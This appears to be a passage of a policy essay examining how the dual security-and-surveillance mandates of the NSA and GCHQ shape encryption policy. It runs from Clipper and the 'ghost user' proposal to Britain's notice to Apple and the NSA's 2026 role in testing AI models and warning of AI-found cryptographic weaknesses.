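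In December 2025, a chair of the working group found no consensus to publish the document (Salowey, 2025). The largest group of participants wanted it as it stood, a significant number wanted changes, and a small but vocal group wanted no document at all. The document passed after two more rounds and several appeals, and by October 2026 it was waiting for final editing.

### What distrust costs when the advice is sound

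A company can have good reason to reject advice that is probably honest. Suppose that following sound advice benefits the company by 10 units and following sabotaged advice harms it by 100. If *q* is the chance of sabotage, the company gains on average only when 10(1 − *q*) is greater than 100*q*, so *q* must be below about 9 per cent. A company that thinks the NSA is honest nine times out of ten should therefore ignore its advice, even though it will miss a benefit of 10 units each time the advice is sound.

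Google had some of this trouble with Speck. It added the cipher to Linux in 2018 so that cheap phones could encrypt their storage, but people objected to the cipher's origin, and Google removed it within months. Its engineers had to design a replacement, which took extra work and delayed encryption on the phones. Few other companies employ people who can design a replacement. Valsorda thinks speculation about the curves harmed confidence in robust systems.

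The loss may be larger when the advice is urgent. The December warning told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. This surprised Bruce Schneier, a prominent cryptographer, because the algorithms are "all relatively new" (Schneier's *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, calls the NSA the most useful source of technical information in the days that followed, although much of the field views it as a malicious actor. He also asks whether the agency had already known of the weaknesses and kept them secret so it could exploit them. He has no evidence that it had, but after Dual EC a denial would persuade few people. A company that delays the move while it wonders what the NSA knew stays exposed to whatever the AI companies found.

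The NSA could lower *q* by giving people advice they can check. In 2000, it might have ended suspicion of the curves by publishing a few lines of code and five timestamps. But by 2013 nobody at the agency seems to have known how Solinas had made the seeds, so the NSA could not have cleared its name even if it had wanted to.

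## Government demands for access to encrypted data

Dual_EC_DRBG gave the NSA a secret way into other people's traffic. Governments have also openly asked for access, so that police and spies can read encrypted calls, messages and files when a judge or minister approves. People can at least debate how much an open demand would weaken everyone's security. Somebody inside the government should be free to raise those security risks, but the official experts have often worked for an agency that also intercepts communications.

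### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed a chip that encrypted calls but let the government decrypt them, and AT&T agreed to recall its first model and sell one with the new chip. In return the government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices, at more than $1,000 each. Blaze (2011), who was a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories during these events, recounts them in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*.

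The Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, relied on "key escrow", meaning that the government kept a copy of each chip's key. A wiretap would have worked like this:

1. Two telephones agree on a fresh 80-bit key for the call.
2. The caller's chip sends a 128-bit "Law Enforcement Access Field". It contains the chip's 32-bit serial number, the call key encrypted with the chip's own permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that lets the receiver detect errors. The chip encrypts the whole field with another key that all Clipper chips share.
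3. An agent records the call, opens the field with the shared key and reads the serial number.
4. Two government offices each send the agent one share of that chip's permanent key. The agent combines the shares bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, so that 0110 and 1101 give 1011. One share alone says nothing about the key.
5. The permanent key unlocks the call key, which unlocks the call.

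The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field, so people couldn't simply leave the field out. But it lacked the other chip's permanent key, so it could check only the field's checksum, not the serial number or the encrypted call key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, and Blaze found that a computer could feed random fields to a chip until one passed, after about 65,000 tries. The call would then be encrypted with the full strength of the NSA's cipher, but an agent who opened the field would not find the call key.

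This flaw let users escape a wiretap but didn't let strangers listen in, so it was more embarrassing for the NSA's surveillance side than for its security side. The agency had given Blaze the test card and agreed that he could publish, and he remembers its staff as "extremely good natured" about the result.

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway. A growing database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves, and the scheme required a special chip just when software was making encryption almost free. Critics also asked why criminals would choose a system that the government had said it could decrypt. The government's main leverage was its power to refuse export licences for strong encryption, and it gave that up around the end of the decade.

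Nobody in the government spoke mainly for users. NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that the NSA had developed the idea, after discussions with NIST, to meet law enforcement agencies' requirements. NIST then issued the standard and became one of the two offices that held the key shares. The best-known technical criticism came from Blaze, who worked for the company that sold the product. Some executives there disliked the criticism, but the laboratory's managers defended his right to publish it.

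In 1992, the FBI warned that encryption and other new technology might make wiretaps useless within three years. According to Blaze's account of the official figures, investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. These figures offer limited reassurance, because investigators may not have applied for wiretaps that they expected to fail, and phones did not yet encrypt most of their contents by default.

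### "Keys Under Doormats" and the investigators' reply

By 2014, governments had begun to demand access to encrypted data. James Comey, then the FBI's director, and David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, called for laws that would make companies provide it. Fifteen computer scientists, including Matt Blaze, replied in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), which makes three technical objections.

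Government access would undo "forward secrecy", which protects old messages even if a company's long-term key is later stolen. Phones provide this protection by making a new key for each conversation and deleting it afterwards. An escrow system has to preserve a way to recover those keys, usually by attaching a copy of each key, encrypted with a government key, to the messages. A thief who had recorded months of traffic could then read all of it by stealing the government key. Many systems also use a single key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so whoever holds the key for investigators could forge messages as well as read them.

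The second objection is complexity. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build the access feature, and because police would use it secretly, outsiders would struggle to test it. The third is that attackers would target the keys. Engineers normally keep such keys offline or split them among several people, but investigators want access quickly.

Some evidence supports these objections. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the lawful wiretapping feature of a Vodafone telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, for ten months. When the NSA tested switches built to meet American wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one submitted. The NSA staff who secure networks therefore had unusually good grounds for doubting exceptional access.

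Admiral James Winnefeld, the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, supported the scientists. He said he would prefer "secure networks and a harder problem for Mike", meaning Michael Rogers, the NSA's director. Winnefeld used the NSA's intelligence but didn't run the agency, and nobody could hold him responsible if it collected less.

Comey replied that building in access from the start is safer than improvising when police arrive with a warrant. The strongest version of this argument is that companies already guard equally dangerous secrets. Apple and Google hold the keys used to sign phone updates as genuine, and anyone who stole one could install almost anything on those phones. If people accept that risk, they might accept one more well-guarded key in exchange for evidence about murders and child abuse.

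In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect of Microsoft, proposed a way for police to unlock seized phones. Each phone would store its passcode in a form that only the maker could decrypt, and police with a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the maker. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently stop it from working normally, so the owner would notice. Nobody could use the system to read a million phones at once, because it requires physical possession of each one.

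Ozzie's design avoids much of the trouble with forward secrecy. But a company rarely uses its update key, and only a few trusted employees handle it. It would use an unlocking key every day to answer requests from thousands of police forces, and some of those requests would be forged. The reply also leaves unsolved how the maker should respond to requests from foreign governments such as China. It shows that access to seized phones need not be reckless, but it does much less for messages in transit.

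Refusing to build in exceptional access has a drawback for defenders too. Blaze points out that investigators can often get the readable text from a computer at either end of a conversation. Doing this by hacking requires security flaws, so a government without exceptional access has a stronger reason to withhold the flaws it finds. AI models let investigators do this kind of hacking with fewer resources, which weakens the case for exceptional access.

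### The ghost in the group chat

In November 2018 Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, and Crispin Robinson, GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis, suggested a way to access encrypted data without a store of keys. They described it in an essay published by Lawfare, and it became known as the "ghost user" proposal.

End-to-end encryption means that only the devices in a conversation have the keys to read its messages. When Ana writes to Ben, her phone asks the messaging company's directory for the public key of each of his devices, and encrypts the message so that each device can read it. Ana normally trusts the company to list only Ben's devices. Under Levy and Robinson's proposal, the company would add a police device to the conversation, and the apps would not notify Ana or Ben. Levy and Robinson said the messages would still be encrypted end to end, with one extra "end". They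 compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone wires.

Martin (2026) recalls in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that they also argued that the details of any such scheme would probably become public, and that criminals would not simply switch services when that happened. This candour was unusual for GCHQ and made a real debate possible.

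In May 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, published an open letter against the idea. They argued that everyone's app would have to contain code for hiding a participant, which an attacker or another government might find a way to use. Many apps also let Ana and Ben compare short codes to check that nobody else has joined. The company would have to make that check misleading, so users could no longer rely on it. Levy answered that the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

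The ghost proposal was a better design than Clipper because police could add a device only to a chosen conversation, and messages sent before the device joined would stay unreadable. But it would damage users' ability to know who is in a conversation, and the rest of the encryption depends on that. In 2023 WhatsApp and Apple began publishing tamper-evident records of users' keys, which help an app detect an unexpected device. A government that wanted a ghost today would probably have to order a company to weaken those checks as well.

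Levy, whose job was to protect British networks, wrote the essay with Robinson, whose job was to break codes. Levy may have examined the idea and honestly thought the risk acceptable, or GCHQ may have wanted a defender's name on a proposal for surveillance. Outsiders couldn't tell which, and the doubt would not have arisen if Levy had worked for another organisation.

### Scanning on the user's own device

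A phone can also inspect a photo or message before encrypting it. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would do this to photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would reduce each photo to a short fingerprint that survives resizing and compare it with fingerprints of known images of child abuse. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would look at the matching photos and report the owner.

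That October, 14 researchers, 11 of whom had written *Keys under doormats*, criticised such schemes in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argued that scanning leaves the encryption intact but searches everybody's device without suspicion, and that a government can later demand that the scanner look for other things. A phone's owner can't tell what the fingerprints on the list represent. Criminals have the scanner on their own phones, so they can alter an image until it stops matching. Someone could also make a harmless picture that matches and send it to an enemy. Researchers had already extracted Apple's matching program and quickly made unrelated images with the same fingerprint, although Apple said a second check on its servers would catch these.

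Fingerprint matching can find only images that somebody has already catalogued. To find new images, or an adult grooming a child in a chat, the phone needs an AI classifier that analyzes the content. Suppose, with invented figures, that a billion people each send 100 innocent photos a month, and the classifier wrongly flags one photo in a thousand. About 95 million people would have at least one false alarm each month. If the company acted only after three flags in a month, about 150,000 people would reach that threshold.

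False alarms aren't random, though that calculation assumes they are. If a parent sends a doctor several photos of a child's rash, each photo may trigger one. In 2021 Google's systems flagged photos that a father in San Francisco had taken for a doctor. Google closed his account, even though the police cleared him. Those systems ran on Google's servers, but a classifier on a phone could make the same mistake.

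Levy and Robinson wrote the best-known reply in July 2022. They found no reason why scanning could not work safely in many situations. They suggested, for example, that several child protection groups should have to approve each entry in a list of fingerprints, and that software should prove to the phone that it was using the approved list. These safeguards address much of the worry about secret additions, but they don't carry over well to classifiers, which have no entries to approve. Inspectors can test a classifier on sample images, but they can't read a list of everything it will flag.

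The NCSC's technical director had again supported a way for the authorities to learn about encrypted content. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has no surveillance mission. That January, it had defended end-to-end encryption, saying that it also keeps children safe because it stops abusers from getting at their pictures and location. A campaign funded by the Home Office was arguing the opposite at the time.

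In December 2022 Apple dropped its scanning plan. On the same day it announced Advanced Data Protection, which would let people encrypt most of their iCloud data so that Apple could not read it.

### Salt Typhoon

Since 1994, American law has required telephone companies to make their networks capable of police wiretaps. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had reached the systems that some companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The next month, the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had copied some information covered by court orders, stolen many customers' call records, and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

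China could use a list of wiretaps to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. Abelson and colleagues had described a precedent nine years earlier, in which Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets. But the Salt Typhoon hackers don't seem to have needed the wiretap systems to get into the telephone networks, which had plenty of ordinary weaknesses. The case therefore supports the objection that access systems attract attackers more strongly than the objection that they let attackers in.

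In December 2024 Jeff Greene of CISA told reporters that "encryption is your friend" for both text messages and calls. CISA then advised officials and others at high risk to make "consistent use of end-to-end encryption" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK cyber security damaged by ‘clumsy Home Office political censorship’*). An FBI official on the call with Greene recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that a company can undo under a court order. Signal, which can't read its users' messages, meets CISA's description but not the FBI's, though a listener could have taken the two as the same advice.

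CISA could give the plainer advice partly because it doesn't wiretap. But the NSA joined CISA and the FBI that month in telling telephone companies to encrypt as much of their traffic as possible. So an agency with a dual mandate can evidently support encryption when a foreign power has broken into its own country's networks.

### Britain's order to Apple

Two months later, newspapers reported that the Home Office had ordered Apple to keep the ability to read data that Advanced Data Protection was designed to hide. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. According to FIPR (2025), a British think tank on technology policy, such a notice requires a provider to retain a way of removing its own security protections, and the provider is not allowed to reveal that it has received one. The order covered iCloud users worldwide, according to a court filing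 listed in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

Apple didn't build a way in, but in February 2025 it stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. For British users who had not already turned it on, Apple now holds the keys to ten kinds of data that it lists as affected, including photos, notes and phone backups. iMessage messages remain end-to-end encrypted, but an ordinary iCloud backup can include the key to a user's stored messages, so the change affects more than the list suggests. Apple can't switch the feature off for people who already use it, and as of November 2026 it had set no deadline for them to do so.

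The United States objected to the order because it reached Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had "agreed to drop its mandate". Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Constantin (2026) describes the new order as limited to British users in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

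Throughout, ministers refused to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), ruled on that secrecy and confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), they inferred that the government had authorised some of the briefings behind the press reports, so hostile states would learn little new from official confirmation. The notice's content remains secret. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear the case in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the act may not allow ministers to regulate which security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its aim requires.

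A government spokesperson said Apple had helped police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". That is a fair description for people who never used the feature, since Apple has always had their keys, but a lawyer who had turned it on to protect clients' files would have to give Apple back a key it no longer has. Police can read a suspect's files only with legal authority, but losing the feature leaves every British customer slightly more exposed to anyone who breaks into Apple's systems. There is no public evidence that an attacker has exploited this.

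Parliament tried to find out whether anyone had weighed that exposure. In a debate recorded by Hansard (2025), Lord Harris of Haringey asked a Home Office minister whether decisions on such notices weighed the general weakening of security against what the security services would gain. The minister said that the government takes privacy very seriously and that he couldn't comment on operational matters. But Lord Harris had asked only about the method, which the minister could have described without admitting that a notice existed. In *Cybersecurity*, a written answer to a question about consulting the NCSC on the loss of Apple's feature, Jarvis (2025) says only that the government "regularly engages" with the NCSC.

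The ICO, which had defended encryption in 2022, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held information about the notice. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but had forbidden the company to discuss the issue in further detail with Congress.

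### The advice that disappeared

In October 2024 the NCSC published a booklet for lawyers, *Cyber security tips for barristers, solicitors and legal professionals*. Under the heading "Turn on encryption", it directed iPhone users to Advanced Data Protection. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC removed the booklet and its web page on 24 February 2025, within days of Apple's withdrawal of that feature, without telling the lawyers' organisations.

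Muffett, a security engineer, drew attention to the removal in the blog post *NCSC, GCHQ, UK Gov't expunge advice to "use Apple encryption" for Barristers*. The NCSC had deleted the document and redirected readers to an older page for people at high risk. That page recommended Apple's Lockdown Mode, which makes a phone harder to hack but does not encrypt files in iCloud. The NCSC at first seemed to have rewritten its advice to leave out the encryption feature, but Muffett then found that the page dated from at least April 2024 and had never included it.

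There is an innocent explanation for removing the advice, but it only justifies deleting one line of the booklet. New users in Britain could no longer follow that advice, and an official body shouldn't recommend something people can't have. Nearly all of the booklet's 37 steps still worked, including encrypting a Windows laptop and making backups.

Computer Weekly's headline calls the removal political censorship by the Home Office. The charge is plausible but unproven, because no public document shows who ordered the removal or why. When the magazine asked the NCSC, the country's technical authority on cyber security, about the removal of its own advice, the NCSC referred it to the Home Office, the department that wanted access to the data. The Home Office also declined to answer.

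### Whose conflict it is

Most of these demands began outside the spy agencies' security and surveillance missions. The FBI wanted Clipper and later a "front door", and the Home Office represents police and child protection officers as well as spies. So the conflict is mainly between parts of a government that want different things from the same encryption. Splitting the NSA or GCHQ would not end it, because a home secretary could send Apple the same notice even if the NCSC left GCHQ.

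The dual mandate has more effect on who can object to these demands. NSA engineers designed Clipper, and the NCSC's technical director helped propose the ghost, so in both cases the government's security experts were working on access. The NCSC has said nothing useful in public about the Apple case. But CISA recommended end-to-end encryption while the FBI was still asking for encryption it could bypass. Ian Brown, a security expert who spoke to Computer Weekly, was among those who warned when the NCSC was founded that it should be separate from GCHQ for this reason.

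The contrast between CISA and the NCSC doesn't isolate the effect of separation, though. CISA spoke after a foreign intrusion, when no secret order restricted what it could say. A separate NCSC would still answer to ministers, and the law's secrecy rules could still stop it from discussing a notice. The existing NCSC has also spoken publicly about encrypted apps. In April 2026, it and foreign partners warned people at high risk that hackers based in Russia were targeting their WhatsApp, Messenger and Signal accounts (NCSC, 2026). That warning concerned a foreign attacker and didn't contradict any British department.

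Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, argued in a November 2021 lecture that if nobody could find a safe technical compromise, security had to come first and end-to-end encryption should be free to spread. He had left the NCSC the year before.

A narrower reform than separation would require the NCSC to assess in writing how each proposed notice would affect security. The Investigatory Powers Act already requires ministers to consider the public interest in secure communications and an independent judge to approve each notice, but it doesn't require either to hear from the NCSC. The assessment could go to the judge, and to the tribunal if a company sued. Because the NCSC would still be part of GCHQ, the judge might also want an opinion from someone outside GCHQ.

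## The NSA as tester, user and gatekeeper of advanced AI models

British ministers can, without asking the NCSC, order a company to keep a way into its customers' files. In the United States, the NSA has the final say on whether an AI model is good enough at hacking to need special handling. President Trump gave the agency that role on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The NSA also uses such models to defend networks and, reportedly, to spy, so it is judging products that it wants to use.

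### What Section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to create a secret test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for early access to the most capable ones.

Clause (a) covers the test, a "classified benchmarking process" with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A benchmark is a set of scored tasks. A hacking benchmark might include finding a known flaw in old code, writing an exploit for it, or getting from one machine to the rest of a simulated company network.

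The three agencies design the test together, but the NSA's director makes the determination. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but doesn't need their agreement. The wording leaves open whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or both. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* reads it as giving the director the final decision on each model. The agencies must consult NIST about the scheme as a whole, but the order doesn't list it among those the director must consult. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body like NIST.

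The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a policy group, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. He noted that a developer can't refuse the label, though it can refuse to hand over its model.

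His objection matters most for models near the threshold. Suppose the benchmark has 40 tasks and the threshold is 30 successes. A model with an independent 70 per cent chance of completing each task would score 28 on average, but would reach 30 or more by chance in about 31 per cent of runs. A developer who saw the score could ask for another run.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary scheme. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies as a covered model, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government. The 30-day limit covers only the period before the partners get access, so the public may wait much longer.

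Those dates would matter for the invented mail server from the first section. Suppose an NSA tester finds the header flaw on the first day and the maker needs 30 days to write a patch. If the NSA tells the maker at once, the patch is ready when the partners receive the model. If the NSA keeps quiet but the maker is one of the partners, the maker can find the flaw on day 31 and patch it by day 61. A maker that is not a partner may have to wait to find the flaw until the general release, when criminals get the model too.

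The two missions are therefore most likely to conflict over the choice of partners. Defenders want a long list that includes the makers of widely used software. Spies have reason to leave out a maker whose product they are exploiting, and they could give another reason for excluding it, such as poor security at its offices. The order favours the defenders because it says early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

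The order is less clear about what the NSA itself may do with a model during the 30 days. It makes access subject to confidentiality, insider-risk and "use" requirements. A rule on use could forbid officials to collect flaws for spying, but the order doesn't define one. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration has declined to release key documents about the scheme. It did so despite having reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for information.

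Under clause (c), Section 3 does not authorize a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. Congress could still create one, and officials could still use other powers, because the clause does not ban licensing. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt pushed into the scheme could not sue under the order.

Some developers may already feel pressured. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and likened the NSA's scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". He didn't name the models or explain how officials had stopped them. If he is right, the scheme is voluntary mainly in name. But a company might also have agreed to hold a model back after seeing what testers had made it do, which is how the scheme should work.

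### Rapid adoption and the AI Security Center

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum about the government's own use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers. The agencies had until early October to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly take on new models from several suppliers.

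The memorandum requires the NSA's director, working with other officials, to write standard methods for testing AI used in national security, draw up basic security practices for it, and start exchanges through which agencies can share data and models. So the NSA helps decide how the government tests AI while also being under orders to adopt it quickly. An official who finds a troubling test result may be delaying a tool that colleagues at the agency are waiting to use.

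The memorandum forbids agencies to develop or use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the pledge more narrowly, as a ban on unlawful surveillance "against the American people". Either version adds little, since it bans what was already illegal. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance but assigns no outside body to check it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's references to rights and privacy "lip service". That seems fair for lawful surveillance, which is most of what the NSA does.

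The memorandum also expands the work of the AI Security Center, which the NSA set up in 2023. The center is to help willing companies protect their most advanced models, including from "distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper copy on a model's answers. This help can include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking the models, vetting of employees and better security for data centres. The NSA's website now lists a "Super Intelligence Security Center", apparently the same body. Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), and official texts now often use "SI".

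The NSA's defenders and spies mostly agree about this work, because neither group wants China to steal an American model. They could disagree about the companies' customers. A foreign official's conversations with an American chatbot may reveal as much as his email, and NSA staff who help secure a company's data centre will learn where it stores such conversations. The memorandum puts no limit on what the NSA may do with what it learns while helping.

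### Mythos and the quarrel with Anthropic

The NSA was using advanced models before it became their official tester. By April 2026 it had Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It has used the model to look for weaknesses in classified American systems and, according to press reports, in foreign networks.

Daily use probably makes the NSA a better tester. Staff who have tried a model on real networks know things that a benchmark score leaves out, such as how often the model stops before finishing a task and how much help it needs. But if the agency advises a developer to hold back a release, its own spies will benefit from the delay, even if the advice is right.

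The NSA got Mythos while its parent department, the Pentagon, was in open conflict with the model's maker, Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

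For the NSA, the dispute was about the difference between "mass" and "unlawful" surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but he worried that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In a letter that Senator Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA's director confirmed that the agency buys some data of this kind, including records of internet traffic entirely within the United States. The records show which machines connected but not what the messages contained.

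The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Congress and the courts decide what surveillance is legal, and a supplier that can veto a lawful use takes over part of an elected government's job. A military unit also can't rely on a tool that its maker might switch off during an operation. Anthropic could answer that any company may refuse to sell something for a purpose it thinks is wrong, and that the law was written before a machine could read all the data the government buys. The privacy board had only one member, which made it harder to leave the matter to official overseers.

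NSPM-11 sided with the Pentagon. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that their staff depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing or sharing intelligence about threats. The NSA could therefore keep examining a developer's models after the rest of the government had ended its contracts with that developer.

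OpenAI said in March that its new agreement with the Pentagon did not cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a further agreement. By late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wanted access to "all" AI models, according to Nextgov, though he didn't say which companies had joined the testing scheme.

A developer that fears its models will be misused for surveillance has a reason to avoid testing by a surveillance agency. With a civilian tester, the developer would not have to give spies an early copy, but the fear would remain because the NSA could still buy the finished product. So far the quarrel doesn't seem to have stopped Anthropic from telling the NSA about dangerous findings.

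### The encryption warning of December 2026

In July, Anthropic published the attack on the HAWK signature scheme and a second result that its researchers had obtained with Mythos Preview, a new attack on a shortened version of AES (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers study it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Neither attack affected systems in use.

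The companies kept other results private. VandeHei reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within NIST, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the affected methods. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards, which suggests that the flaws lie in the older public-key methods those standards replace.

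When the first reports arrived, the NSA's defenders and codebreakers would both have wanted every detail. The defenders needed to know which systems were weak and how long they had to replace them. The codebreakers would have wanted the method, which might decrypt new traffic as well as messages the NSA had already stored. The companies also told CAISI, so the NSA was never the only agency that knew.

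Officials then asked the companies to pause this line of work, according to VandeHei, who could not establish whether all of them did. One fear was that China might steal the results. A defender would support a pause to prevent that theft and to give everyone time to upgrade. A codebreaker would also support it, to keep the method from rivals and to prevent a publication that would prompt targets to look for better encryption. As in the situation imagined in the first section, both sides of the agency would make the same request for opposite reasons.

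If the NSA's own codebreakers kept developing the attack while the companies paused their work, the pause served surveillance at least in part. If officials tied the pause to a date for warning the public, it looks more like defence. Whether either happened is not public. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is an odd view for companies content to stop to cite, so they may have disagreed with the request or read it narrowly.

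On 2 December, the NSA (2026) publicly urged a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption, warning that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to read later. It gave special attention to the signatures that devices use to check their built-in software, because owners may have to buy new hardware to replace them.

The harm done in the months before the warning depends on how long messages must stay secret. Suppose an attacker will be able to exploit the weakness in *z* years, and a message must stay secret for *x* years after it is sent. An attacker who records a message sent *t* years from now will be able to read it while it still matters if *t* + *x* is greater than *z*.

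Suppose *z* is 5. A login code that expires within minutes has an *x* of almost zero, so a bank that upgrades within three years loses nothing by hearing of the problem four months late. The plans of a submarine have an *x* of perhaps 20, so an attacker can benefit from every message about them that the company sends before it upgrades. If the company starts only when someone warns it, four months of official silence add four months of readable messages. The same silence helps the NSA's codebreakers, because a warning would protect their targets' future traffic, though not what the codebreakers have already recorded.

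The NSA's early, public warning is the best evidence in the episode that its security mission prevailed. Codebreakers would have wanted to delay or withhold the warning, while defenders would have wanted it issued as soon as they had sound advice to give. The NSA issued it sooner than even the companies had expected, VandeHei reports. The agency also made it public, although it could have sent secret instructions to the owners of classified systems and left foreign governments uninformed.

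The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the secret was already getting out, and a spy agency gives up less by announcing something that others may soon announce. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of rumours that AI was about to break modern encryption. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on two of the new quantum-resistant standards. Independent cryptographers replied that the attack needed even more computing power than older attacks that were already impractical.

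Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA's warning named neither the companies nor the algorithms at risk. A defender might withhold the names so that attackers don't know where to look, but a codebreaker might also withhold them so that targets don't know what to replace first. The omission matters little to an organisation that can upgrade everything, but a hospital that can afford to upgrade only a third of its equipment this year can't tell which third is most urgent.

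Vagueness also caused confusion. On the day of the warning, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said jointly that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented this as the government contradicting its own spy agency, although the NSA had joined in the statement. The two messages are compatible, because an upgrade that takes years has to begin before the danger arrives. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on digital signatures, still fell sharply.

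Anthropic and OpenAI acted on the advice themselves and now plan to move their systems to the new encryption by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now. They also said they had consulted the government closely about "what to disclose and when", so officials had some influence over when private researchers published their results. Neither the companies nor the government has said whether the officials came from the NSA's defensive side, its codebreaking side or both.

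### The NSA or a civilian tester

VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis. He is probably right for now. Judging whether a claimed attack on a cipher is real takes professional codebreakers, and most of the government's work at Fort Meade. A tester should also know which hacking techniques foreign services use, and much of that information is classified. If the agency had learned of the cryptographic findings through a civilian office with no codebreakers, a useful warning might have taken longer.

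Secrecy also has practical benefits. Developers who knew the benchmark's tasks could train their models to pass or fail them. A good hacking test may also include real, unpatched flaws, which anyone who stole the test could exploit. These are reasons to hide the tasks, but not the scores. Once a model is on sale, its users can find out for themselves how well it hacks, so attackers would gain little from a published score, while hospitals and software makers would learn how urgently they need to prepare.

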